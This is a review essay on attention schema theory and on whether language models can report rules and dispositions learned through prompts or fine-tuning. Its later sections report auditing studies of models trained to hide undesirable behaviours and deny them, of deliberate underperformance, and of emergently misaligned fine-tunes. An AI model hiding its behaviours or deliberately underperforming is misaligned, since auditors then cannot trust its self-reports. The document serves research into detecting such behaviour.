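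On either reading, people applied something they had learned to positions they had not been trained on. This is modest evidence against the idea that they learned strictly separate habits, but it does not favour a self-model over a model of the world. Someone with a model of the world, who had learned that lines appear to the right of rings, would look to the right of a ring in a new place. So would someone with a self-model, who had learned to extend their attention to the right of wherever it was drawn.

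The comparison with the arm makes a model of the world look like the more likely explanation. When experimenters push on someone's arm, they change how the arm responds to the brain's commands, so a model of the arm has to change too. In the ring task, participants' attention works as it did before, and only the location of the lines is new to them. Similarly, a fielder who learns that a certain batter tends to hit to the right doesn't need a new model of their own arm to reach for the ball.

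Wilterson and colleagues say that their results could have other explanations. The last row of the earlier table suggests a way to test one. After training people with the red ring, experimenters could sometimes add a sudden stimulus a few places away, timed to pull attention off the ring. Faster responses just to the right of the new stimulus would suggest that people's learning was tied to their attention, while faster responses to the right of the ring would suggest that it was tied to the ring. The added stimulus would have to look very unlike a ring, or people might treat it as another cue. A brain that used both kinds of model could work out the correct move from the new starting point, so faster responses to the right of the ring would not refute the theory as a whole.

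### Rival theories of awareness

Global workspace theory holds that people become aware of information when the brain boosts it enough to broadcast it to many systems at once, including those for memory, speech and decisions. It offers a simple explanation of the ring results that doesn't require a model of attention. When people see the ring, its location reaches whichever system learns the rule. The rule can stay inside that system without being broadcast, so people can't report it. When the ring is hidden, its signal may be strong enough to attract attention but too weak to reach the learning system.

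Wilterson and colleagues object to the simplest version of the theory, in which awareness is just the highest level of attention. If that were right, people would never attend more to something when they are unaware of it than when they are aware of it. As counterevidence, they cite a 2006 experiment by Tsushima and colleagues, which Thorat and Chopra describe in detail. Participants picked out two digits from a rapid stream of letters while dots moved in the background. The dots distracted them most when only 5% moved in the same direction, too few for people to tell the direction. When 20% moved together, the distraction was no longer detectable. Lowering the contrast of the dots made the motion harder to see, and the percentage that distracted people most shifted accordingly.

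According to attention schema theory, people can't hold back attention that their schema hasn't registered. A defender of global workspace theory could answer that the brain suppresses the motion once it has been broadcast to the systems that control attention. Thorat and Chopra count this experiment among the best evidence linking awareness to the control of attention. But they warn that a stronger signal might both make people aware of the motion and trigger the control process, without awareness contributing to that control.

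Higher-order theories tie awareness to how people represent their own minds. According to these theories, the ring participants would know the rule without representing themselves as knowing it. This describes their situation well, but it doesn't explain why seeing the ring should help them learn. Wilterson and colleagues likewise object that the simplest higher-order theory has no specific implications for attention.

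*Illusionism Big and Small* classes the attention schema theory as an unusual higher-order theory, because the representation of attention is not an explicit or deliberate thought. In *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) try to reconcile it with its rivals, the higher-order thought and global workspace theories. Roughly, the schema would be a higher-order representation of what is in the global workspace. If the theories can be combined this way, the ring results are unlikely to distinguish between them.

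The psychologist Axel Cleeremans proposes that the brain learns to be conscious. In his account, the brain constantly and unconsciously learns to describe its own activity to itself, and people become aware of what they know as these descriptions develop. The quality of the knowledge also matters, because a weak or unstable representation is hard to describe. Participants in the ring task would therefore have changed their behaviour before their brains had learned to describe the change.

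This suggests that people should tend to become aware of the rule with enough practice, which the attention schema theory doesn't predict. In the scanner study, only one of the 19 people who saw the red ring had noticed the likely side after 600 trials with an 85% rule. That is slight evidence against Cleeremans's account, but he could reply that the knowledge behind a ten-millisecond advantage is still weak. A better test would continue for several sessions and check whether awareness appears after the effect has grown.

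### Self-knowledge as interpretation

Some researchers doubt that people have much direct access to their own mental processes. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that when people explain their behaviour, they often rely on plausible theories about what would cause someone to behave that way. They cited, for example, the people who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has since developed a more general account, in which people learn about their own thoughts with the same faculty they use to understand others, by interpreting what they do, feel, see and say to themselves.

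On this view, we would expect the ring participants to report nothing, because a ten-millisecond difference in speed, with their eyes still, gave them almost nothing to interpret.

Graziano similarly thinks that people use attention schemas to model other people's attention as well as their own, and so to predict what others will do. But in his theory the brain has a source of information about its own attention that is separate from anything an observer could see, whereas Carruthers thinks self-knowledge does not need such a source.

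Researchers could compare the two views by asking participants which way their attention tended to go, then showing observers the displays and reaction times and asking them the same question about the participants. If participants did better than the observers, interpreting the shared evidence would not be enough to explain their answers. Recent tests for privileged access in language models use the same logic. If participants did no better, that would not refute the attention schema theory, because the theory doesn't require people to be able to report what the schema contains.

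### From a model of attention to a claim of experience

The theory's second, more ambitious claim is about why people say they are aware. Wilterson and colleagues argue that everything people say about themselves, including that they have an inner experience, must come from information in the brain. The attention schema represents attention as something that takes hold of objects and makes them available for thought and action, but it leaves out the physical mechanism. A brain that relied on this description would conclude that it had a non-physical power to grasp things mentally, and people would call that power awareness.

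David Chalmers calls the task of explaining why people think consciousness is so hard to explain the *meta-problem*. The attention schema theory is a proposed solution, but critics doubt that it is complete. Thorat and Chopra summarise closely related objections from Chalmers, in *How can we solve the meta-problem of consciousness?* (2020), and François Kammerer, in *House of Mirrors* (2026). A simplified model may explain why people's picture of their own awareness is incomplete, but it does not explain why experience seems impossible to reduce to anything physical, or why people find this so convincing.

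The body schema also leaves out the mechanism, since it contains nothing about muscle fibres or nerve signals, but people don't conclude that their arms are non-physical. Graziano and Webb partly answer this by arguing that attention, unlike a colour, has no location, edge or brightness, so a model of attention would depict something real but vague and intangible. But something can seem vague and still seem physically explainable. Most people can't say where a feeling of tiredness is or what shape it has, yet they readily accept a physical explanation of why they are tired.

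Kammerer defends *illusionism*, the view that conscious experience, as people usually conceive of it, is an illusion, so he isn't rejecting the theory out of belief in a non-physical mind. He argues that this illusion is much stronger than ordinary ones. People who look at a visual illusion can accept that two lines are the same length even though they still look different, but most people find it very hard even to make sense of the idea that they only seem to be having experiences. Many of the brain's models leave out detail, so missing detail alone doesn't explain why this illusion is so hard to recognise as one.

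What the theory takes awareness to be also isn't always clear. *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, a reply to Chalmers, describes him as puzzled about whether awareness is supposed to be the attention schema or something else. Graziano (2020) reports that the objection he hears most often is that consciousness covers much more than attention, so the brain might need a broader model of the mind.

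Some evidence supports that last objection. Thorat and Chopra describe a 2011 study of GY, a man with blindsight. Experimenters adjusted the contrast of the images so that he judged them about equally well in his normal and blind fields (76% and 79% correct). He reported seeing them on 43% of trials in the normal field and 3% in the blind one. When he could bet on his answers, he bet about as often in both fields, but betting correlated more strongly with being right in the normal field (0.52) than in the blind one (0.30). Awareness went with better judgement of his own accuracy, which a model of attention alone doesn't obviously explain. Thorat and Chopra suggest that the brain might model several of its own processes, including attention.

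These are serious objections to the theory as an account of consciousness, but they matter little for the ring task. The brain could use a schema to control attention even if the schema had nothing to do with why people believe they have experiences. Thorat and Chopra argue that each step of the theory needs its own evidence. So although the ring results agree with Graziano's account of control, that agreement does not support his explanation of experience.

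### An artificial agent that tracks its own attention

In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested whether a schema helps a system control attention. They trained a small neural network to play a game of catch, in which the agent moves a paddle along the bottom row of a 10-by-10-pixel grid to catch a falling ball. The ball falls in ten steps, first diagonally and then straight down. It changes direction at an unpredictable point, so the agent has to keep watching it.

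Most of what the agent sees is noise. Outside the bottom row, every pixel without the ball is randomly black or grey at each step. The ball is also black, so it looks the same as a black noise pixel. Only a movable square of three by three pixels, the "attention spotlight", is free of this noise. The spotlight starts on the ball, as if the ball's appearance had captured it, and the agent has to steer it from then on. At each step, the agent gains half a point if the ball is in the spotlight and loses half a point if it isn't. It also gains two points for catching the ball or loses two for missing it.

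The attention schema is a second grid of the same size that shows only the position of the spotlight, not the ball. The agent has to learn that vision is better inside the spotlight and how to steer it. In the theory's terms, the experimenters supplied the descriptive part of the schema and left the network to learn the predictive part.

With the schema, the agent learned to follow the ball and catch it. If the experimenters disabled the schema after training, the agent's performance fell sharply. If they removed it before training, the agent learned poorly. In principle, the agent could have done without the schema, because the spotlight shows up in the noise as a clean square, with either no black pixels or just one, the ball. But 10 of the 512 possible noise patterns in a square also look like this, and the noisy part of the grid has 56 possible squares, so about one false spotlight would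 appear by chance in a typical frame. The agent could have ruled many of these out by comparing successive frames, but this is much harder than reading the spotlight's position off a second grid.

So it's not very surprising that the schema helped. A driver who can see where the car is will steer better than one who has to work it out from faint clues. But the result does show that a controller can benefit greatly from a description of its attention even when it has enough information to manage without one.

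The agent also had no way to report anything, since its only actions were to move the spotlight and the paddle. It shows that a system's behaviour can depend on a model of its own state that the system cannot report. It does not explain why a person, who can talk, is unable to describe what their attention has learned.

The catch game left open whether a network can develop an attention schema without being given one. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) found that it can, if controlling attention requires keeping track of it. According to Thorat and Chopra, the representation that emerged did not have to be a perfect copy of the attentional state.

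This finding is relevant to the ring task because tracking attention may not be essential there. The ring draws attention to itself, so its location is already a good guide to where attention is, and the rule about rings and lines can be enough. The catch agent couldn't do this because its spotlight could drift away from the ball and nothing else clearly marked where it had gone. People would have more reason to use a schema in a version of the ring task where attention often ended up somewhere other than the ring.

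### A version for transformers

Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, added a schema to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer divides its input into pieces, such as words or patches of an image, and its "attention" is a set of scores that determine how much each piece influences the others. The added module compresses these scores into entries from a limited codebook of patterns, reconstructs the scores from those entries, and adds the reconstructed scores to the originals. The codebook is meant to act as the schema because it describes the network's attention in simplified form.

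The module improved accuracy on most of the image tasks, though by very different amounts. When networks had to switch between two questions about images of dots, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 96.7%. On a set of eye-disease images, it rose from 83.44% to 83.46%. The module also made networks more resistant to one method of altering images to fool them. Results with a second method were mixed, and on one standard set of images, the networks with the module did worse at every strength of that method.

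The gains on language tasks were mostly small, and some were not statistically significant. The comparison also seems to have favoured the module. Saxena and colleagues started from a trained language model, and write that they reset the last layer of the ordinary version to random values but kept the trained weights in every layer of the version with the module. The ordinary version therefore had more to relearn, which might account for some of the difference.

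Even where the gains are large, they may not come from modelling attention. The module gives the network extra processing and forces information through a narrow set of patterns, and either could help by itself. Comparing it with a module of the same size that compresses something other than the attention scores could separate these explanations. The network used the codebook differently for photographs of objects and of house numbers, but similarly across eight eye diseases. This suggests that the codes reflect the type of image, but it doesn't show that the network uses them as a description of itself. Like the catch agent, these networks had no way to report on their attention, since the tasks required only answers about images and text.

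Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, surveys systems based on the attention schema and the global workspace, and finds that none is claimed to perform the kind of conscious processing found in humans. Simulations can still show that a mechanism would work and under what conditions a system benefits from it. They can also reveal questions that a verbal theory leaves open, such as whether the schema must be accurate. But they can't show that the brain uses the same mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

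The most useful simulation of the ring task would compare three agents with rival mechanisms. One would learn a separate habit for each ring position, another would learn where lines appear relative to rings, and the third would learn how to adjust its own attention. Researchers could put all three through the sixth experiment, with the same 16 trained positions and the same 308 trials afterwards. If only the agent with separate habits lost the effect at the new positions while keeping it at the old ones, the fading in the human data would be worth replicating with more people. If the other two agents behaved identically, researchers would need a different task to distinguish them, such as one with a stimulus that pulls attention off the ring.

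## Language models that follow rules they do not state

A language model is a neural network that continues text, one word or part of a word at a time. It can pick up an unstated rule in two ways. A user can put examples of the rule in the *prompt*, the text that the model continues. This doesn't change the network, and the next conversation starts without the examples. Alternatively, a developer can fine-tune the model on the examples, which adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The change carries over into every later conversation, even though the examples are not in the prompt.

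People pick up the rule in the ring task within about ten minutes, so its time scale looks more like that of learning from a prompt than that of fine-tuning. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) likens learning from a prompt to working memory and to the brain's fast memory for single episodes. Learning from a prompt and fine-tuning may work in similar ways. *Learning without training* (2025) found that examples in a prompt change a network's computations much as fine-tuning on the same examples would.

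In testing for awareness, it matters whether the learner can look back at the examples when the experimenter asks about the rule. Someone who has just finished the ring task can't look back over the 200 trials. A model with the examples in its prompt can, so it may work out the rule when asked, even if the rule played no part in its earlier answers. A fine-tuned model in a new conversation has only the changes that training made to its weights. Fine-tuning is therefore the closer parallel to the human task, although a participant remembers doing the task and the model does not.

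### Rules in the prompt

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) tests language models on a task in which people learn an invented adjective. Objects vary in size, colour and shape, and a hidden rule determines which are "wudsy". The model labels a small set of objects, then sees the correct labels before moving on to the next set. There are 25 sets, with about 75 objects in all. Of the 112 rules, 34 can be stated with only words like "and", "or" and "not", as in "blue or small". The other 78 also depend on the rest of the set, as in "the same colour as another object".

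GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of the objects correctly in the last quarter of the task for the simpler rules, compared with 93.2% for people. In a second experiment, Loo and colleagues had GPT-4 state its rule before labelling each set. Its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, but by the end, the stated rule was equivalent to the true one for only 15 of the 34 simpler rules (44.1%) and for none of the other 78.

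Loo and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that the stated rules and the labels come from a common representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule immediately before the labels, so it could have followed what it had just written. The agreement doesn't show that it used the same rule for labelling when it did not have to state one. Its accuracy on the simpler rules fell from 98.7% to 93.4% when it had to state them, which hints that it had been using something better than the rules it could state. This evidence is weak because the researchers ran each list only once per experiment.

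A wrong rule can also accurately describe what the model learned. Under one of the hidden rules, everything was wudsy except circles that were not blue. GPT-4 answered "rectangle or triangle", which fits 93% of the labels. Similarly, people in the grammar experiments did well with partial knowledge of letter pairs, which they could report. There is no human figure to compare with the 44.1%. The psychologists who designed the task asked people to describe their rules but did not analyse the descriptions, which they found much vaguer than the rules people seemed to be applying.

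*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) adapted three artificial-language experiments for two other OpenAI models, gpt-4o and o3-mini. In the first experiment, the models read paragraphs containing nine invented nouns. In one version, five of the nouns took the plural ending "-ka" and the other four each had their own ending. The models then filled in plurals for new nouns, and the experimenters asked the models how they had decided.

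The o3-mini model used "-ka" 75.6% of the time and identified it as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs. The gpt-4o model used it 41.7% of the time and never identified it correctly. Choosing at random among the five endings would give "-ka" 20% of the time, and copying its frequency in the paragraphs would give about 75%, so it's doubtful that gpt-4o had learned much of a rule, even one it could not state.

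In the second experiment, the models read 24 sentences in which certain short words had to precede certain longer ones, and then judged new sentences with the examples still in view. The o3-mini model rejected nearly all the new sentences, and in many runs it accurately explained that it accepted only sentences matching the examples. When the experimenters asked it to correct faulty sentences, it got almost all of them right by referring back to the examples. A researcher who looked only at the corrections might have mistakenly concluded that it knew the grammar.

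In the third experiment, Ma and Xu gave the models the same seven questions that people had answered after learning one of two letter-string grammars. People had chosen from several answers, but the models had to produce their own, so the results can't be used to compare how much people and models knew. The models also saw 120 strings, while people saw 480. Both did better on the questions after learning the simpler grammar, as any learner should, because a simpler grammar is easier to describe. Ma and Xu call the questions a test of implicit knowledge, but many researchers would count correct answers as a sign of explicit knowledge.

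### Stating a rule and acting on it in a game

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities in a set of text games called *Hero's Journey*. To defeat a castle's guardian, the player has to bring the right weapon, which depends on the guardian's class and role. The player isn't told this rule but can infer it from accounts of earlier adventures in the prompt. In four of the eight tasks the rule determines which item to bring, and in the other four it determines the steps to take and their order.

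To measure how well players acted on the rule, the researchers multiplied their success rate by an efficiency score:

*efficiency* = (*n* ÷ *t* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of attempts needed to try every option, and *t* is the number the player used. With nine options, a player who succeeds on the first attempt scores 1, on the third 0.25, and on the ninth 0. To measure how well players could state the rule, the researchers asked them to describe it and had another model grade the description from 0 to 2.

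The two scores had a correlation of 0.54 across six models and eight tasks, compared with 0.85 for people. With only 48 data points, the true correlation for models could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. The human figure comes from just seven participants, each of whom attempted only some of the tasks, so the difference between models and people is suggestive at best. Some models are also better than others at everything, and some tasks are easier in every respect, so the models' scores would correlate to some extent even if no model ever used the rule it stated.

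The correlation was much stronger for rules about items (0.72) than for rules about steps (0.36). Some models scored well in the game even though their descriptions of the rule were almost worthless, and they outperformed people who described it equally poorly. Zheng and colleagues think these models may have been copying from the earlier adventures. If those adventures mention only a few weapons, a player who picks one of them will often be right.

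To test whether the models were copying, the researchers varied how many of the earlier adventures the prompt contained. In one task, performance peaked when the prompt held too few to reveal the rule, then fell as more were added, as it would for a player choosing among the weapons already mentioned. Copying is a reasonable explanation for the models that couldn't state the rules, but the researchers have not shown it directly, because the two models they tested this way could partly state them.

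GPT-5.4-mini also showed the opposite failure. It scored higher when it only had to name the right item or procedure than when it had to carry out the whole sequence in the game. It could have the answer and still fail to use it, so a low score in the game doesn't prove that a model has missed the rule.

### Models that describe what fine-tuning taught them

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues tested whether a model can describe a behaviour that it learned only from examples. They fine-tuned models on data that showed the behaviour but never described it, then asked the models about it without including the examples in the prompt. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that had learned to make risky economic choices described its attitude to lotteries as "risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026)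 gives another example, in which a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with openly available models. They counted 100% of answers as self-aware for risky choices and 82% for insecure code. In the third experiment, the model had learned to steer conversations to get the other person to say a particular word. They counted 72% and 68% of its answers about this goal as self-aware for the two words tested.

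One question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and another asked for a rating of risk tolerance from 0 to 100. In research on people, these are called forced choices and prompted questions, and a model with no knowledge would sometimes guess right. But guessing is unlikely to explain the high scores. Bozoukov and colleagues could reproduce them by adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. When they used the pattern from the risk training with the code questions, or the reverse, only 10% to 22% of the answers counted as self-aware.

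One pattern is enough, perhaps because the training made the model more inclined towards risk in everything it writes, including what it writes about itself. Whether or not such reports count as introspection, they can change when the model's behaviour changes. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models to behave harmfully and then fine-tuned them back. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first fine-tuning than before it or after the second.

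Outside such experiments, models' descriptions of themselves can be much less informative. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between how models said they would behave and how they actually behaved across nine behavioural tests.

### Acting on a rule before being able to report it

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) studied preferences that, unlike risk-seeking, no single word describes. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the researchers trained two models to choose between options using random weightings of several attributes, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models' reports correlated with the weightings implied by their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the training couldn't guess the weightings.

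Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, followed the same kind of learning over time, which makes theirs the closest parallel to the human experiments. Their models chose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had five hidden preferences *p*, one for each attribute *x* (noise, price and so on), and preferred the option with the higher value:

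*value* = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + *p*₃*x*₃ + *p*₄*x*₄ + *p*₅*x*₅

The researchers trained the model only on choices, never on reports of its preferences. They then used its choices to infer the preferences it had learned, and compared these with the true preferences and with those the model reported.

| Saved copy of the 32-billion-parameter model | Choices match true preferences | Reports match choices |
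|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. At the earlier checkpoint, the model followed the rule well but could barely report it. By the later checkpoint, its choices had improved slightly and its reports had improved a great deal. Cleeremans's account predicts that people also learn to follow a rule before they can report it.

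The researchers also found some evidence of why the reports lagged. A network processes its input in a series of layers. When they removed the effects of training layer by layer, they found that the later copy relied on layers five or six places earlier than the first copy did. They suggest that the model already has machinery for putting information into words, and that preferences stored too late in the series can guide choices but can't reach this machinery.

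They tested this with a smaller, 40-layer model. Its reports had stayed poor when they trained all the layers, but became markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. So a system can hold information where it controls behaviour but can't be used for reporting. Researchers often propose something similar for people, but they can't move a person's knowledge to an earlier stage of processing to check.

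Not all models showed this pattern. Qwen3 models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its preferences accurately, and two of the smaller ones tended to report the opposite of what they did. A large model from the Gemma family learned to report without the long delay. The reports also concerned fictional characters, so a model that accurately reports what Gregor Samsa wants in a washing machine may have learned only about Gregor Samsa and not about itself, just as someone who often shops for a friend learns what the friend likes.

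### Training an add-on to report what was learned

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to train the ability to report directly. An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and train while the original weights stay fixed. Shenoy and colleagues wanted a single adapter that would make any altered version of a model describe how it had been altered. They built it like this:

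1. They made hundreds of altered versions of one model, each with its own known behaviour. One always chose the cheapest home, for example, and another kept mentioning tidal pools. To get training examples, they usually told the original model to behave in this way, kept the responses that did so, and left the instruction out of the data.
2. For each version, they wrote a correct description of its behaviour in the first person.
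3. They attached the same new adapter to one altered version after another and asked general questions, such as whether it did anything unusual with certain prompts. They adjusted only the shared adapter, so as to make the correct description more likely.
4. They had the adapter produce reports on versions it had not yet seen. Another model graded these, and further training favoured accurate reports over inaccurate ones.
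5. They attached the finished adapter to new altered models and asked the same kinds of question.

The method works because of the third step. The same question has a different correct answer for each altered version, so the adapter can't succeed by memorising one answer and has to use whatever distinguishes the versions.

A comparison of three Qwen3 models used only the first three steps of training. Without the adapter, the models' reports were correct less than 10% of the time at every size. With it, accuracy rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. These figures are for behaviours that were not in the adapter's training data, although other behaviours of the same kinds were.

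The low unaided scores seem to conflict with the high ones in the experiments by Betley and by Bozoukov. Differences in the questions probably explain part of the gap. A model asked "Do you do anything unusual?" has to work out which behaviour to report, which it doesn't have to do when asked "Do you prefer risk or safety?" People show a similar gap between prompted and open questions. Many of the behaviours here also appeared only in certain circumstances, which makes them harder to report.

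A harder test used 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model. Their developers had given them undesirable behaviours unlike those in the adapter's training and had trained them not to admit to these. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 correctly described their behaviour at least once. However, the 56 models share only 14 behaviours, and "at least once" is a lenient standard. If a given description turned up by chance in 2% of answers, it would appear at least once in 100 answers about 87% of the time.

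False reports therefore matter as much as correct ones. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often invents behaviours, usually ones from its training. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers from two models that were deliberately underperforming, and in 15.8% of answers from similar models that were not. This gives a d' of about 0.56, so the reports carried some information, but a single report would be weak evidence.

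In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested the adapter method on eight other fine-tuned models. They asked each question five times and counted it as a success if any answer was correct. The success rate was 100% for two of the models and under 10% for three others, and two very similar behaviours had rates at opposite extremes. Where the method failed completely, more than 95% of the answers described a behaviour the model did not have, and a confident false report is worse for an auditor than no report.

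Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out an ability that the models already have. Even adding one fixed pattern at a single layer of a 14-billion-parameter model made correct reports 2.38 times as common as without it. This pattern is the same for every model, so it can't contain the answers. The information must come from the altered model. But training the adapter may have created the model's ability to use that information to describe itself, in which case the low unaided scores were a fair measure of what the model could report before.

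### Changes that nobody set out to teach

In those experiments, developers chose a behaviour, trained it in, and asked about it. Fine-tuning can also have side effects. A company that trains a model on ordinary customer-service conversations might unintentionally make it more willing to help with harmful requests. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, asked whether adapters could report such side effects.

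Researchers collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had made public, mostly for their own purposes. They gave each model and its original version 1,523 safety-test prompts on 13 topics and scored how far the responses complied with harmful requests. The difference between their scores showed whether fine-tuning had made the model safer, riskier or neither on each topic. The researchers then trained adapters on most of the models and nine of the topics, and asked the remaining models how they had changed.

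| Method (Qwen3-14B) | New models, familiar topics | New models, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided report | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always the commonest answer in training | 64.6% | 48.4% |
| Simple classifier reading internal activity | 66.4% | 45.0% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% |
| Modified adapter | 72.6% | 56.3% |

Unaided reports scored below the roughly 33% expected from random guessing, so the models must either have favoured a wrong answer or often failed to give a usable one. A standard adapter raised the score substantially, but on new topics it did no better than always giving the most common answer. The modified adapter, which handles the effects of fine-tuning separately from the rest of the model's activity, did better. But with a second model, Gemma 3 12B, it beat this baseline on new topics by less than one percentage point.

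The simple classifier did about as well as the standard adapter. It predicts the label directly from the model's internal activity and doesn't produce a self-report. Its success shows that the activity contains information about the change that the model can fail to put into words. Yoshida and colleagues point out that adapters can also describe a change in detail, and found that they improved these longer reports in every comparison. Only about a tenth of the 213 models served as new test cases, so small differences between the methods may not hold up.

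### Where the comparison with people fails

An experimenter can question a model thousands of times from exactly the same starting point. Fatigue and forgetting don't affect its answers, and earlier questions can't teach it the rule, so researchers no longer have to choose between asking early and avoiding giving the rule away. They can also easily run a test that needs 4,000 answers, which would be impractical with people. But those answers are evidence about only one model. To learn how models in general behave, researchers have to train many of them, just as psychologists have to test many people.

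Researchers can also teach identical copies of a model opposite rules, save copies throughout training, or confine learning to certain layers. In the ring task, the effect is small compared with the noise in reaction times and the differences between people. Two copies of a model can be identical except for the rule they learned, so any consistent difference between their reports must come from that rule.

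Researchers know exactly which examples taught a model its new behaviour, so they can search them for any sentence that states the rule and remove it, as Shenoy and colleagues did for some behaviours. Psychologists also know what they showed their participants, but not what the participants noticed. However, models were originally trained on vast amounts of other text, and a plausible self-description may come from that text, much as people may explain their choices with common-sense theories.

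The largest difference between people and language models is in how to interpret a failure to report a rule. When a participant says "no", psychologists worry about caution, forgetting or a poorly worded question. A developer may have trained a model not to disclose a behaviour, as with the 56 test models, so its denial may not indicate what information it has. Training can also supply stock answers. Kutsyk and Zieliński suggest that models asked about themselves tend to give general claims about being helpful and harmless.

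Most of the fine-tuned models above also followed their rule in a large share of their choices, while the ring participants responded only about ten milliseconds faster when the target followed the rule. For a fairer comparison, researchers could try to produce a similarly weak effect in a model. They could fine-tune one copy on a text version of the ring task with a 70% rule favouring the right, and another copy with a rule favouring the left. As in the original task, the rule would not determine the correct answer. Instead of reaction times, they could measure the small change in the probability that each copy assigns to the correct answer when the target follows its rule. They could then ask both copies which side was more likely. If the first copy said "right" no more often than the second, even over thousands of answers, that would be far better evidence that the learner can't report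 its rule than any interview with 25 people.

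## Tests of whether a model's self-report draws on its own workings

People who judge a model by its self-reports can wrongly conclude that it hasn't learned a disposition because the model doesn't report it, or that it has introspective access because its report is correct.

A model may fail to report what guides its choices because that information never reaches whatever produces its reports. This seems true of the early checkpoint that Atkinson and colleagues studied, which chose well but described its preferences badly. A model may also have the information but be asked the wrong question, or training may have taught it to deny what it could otherwise report.

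A model that correctly reports a disposition may be drawing on the disposition itself, which is what introspective access requires. It may instead have inferred the disposition from its earlier output, as any reader could, or be repeating its training text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its architecture.

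### Reading the thermometer

A language model's *temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) had a model write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. On their "lightweight" definition, a correct answer counts as introspection if the temperature helped cause it.

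Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and later shows them the thermometer, the person can correctly report a fever without introspecting. Song and colleagues therefore require *privileged access*, meaning that a system has knowledge of itself that an observer with the same behavioural data would lack. More precisely, the system must learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could by any method that takes no more computation.

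Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write "factual" or "crazy" sentences at many sampling temperatures. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

Temperature was an unpromising thing to ask about because the software applies it to the network's output and never gives it to the network as input. The stricter definition also depends on what tools outsiders have. If engineers invented an easy way to probe some internal state, a model that had been introspecting on that state would no longer count as doing so, although nothing inside it had changed. This definition is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether asking the model saves any work. Researchers also need tests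 of what causes a report to find out where it comes from.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model has privileged access to its own workings by comparing it with an outside observer. They fine-tuned a model to predict features of its own responses, such as the second character of its answer to a given prompt. They then fine-tuned another model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. If both models relied only on those facts, they should have predicted the first model's new responses about equally well. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, did so 31.8% of the time.

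Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so it was not just repeating the facts it had been trained on. Models' advantage over outsiders did not extend to predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

A model can predict its own answers without having a self-model. When asked for the second character of its answer, it could start working out the answer and read off the character. Its advantage over an outsider, who can't do this, would come from running the process rather than from a stored description of it. An experiment by Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, fits this explanation. They fine-tuned a small model on 500 prompts to produce arbitrary first or second words. Afterwards the model was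 better at predicting its first or second word, although the training had included no questions about itself.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise another objection to the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o. If Llama answers questions about itself by giving whatever response seems natural to it, it will often be right, but so would a near twin of Llama. They therefore tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. For pairs of sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂, they measured each model's preference directly:

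*direct preference* = log P(*S*₁) − log P(*S*₂)

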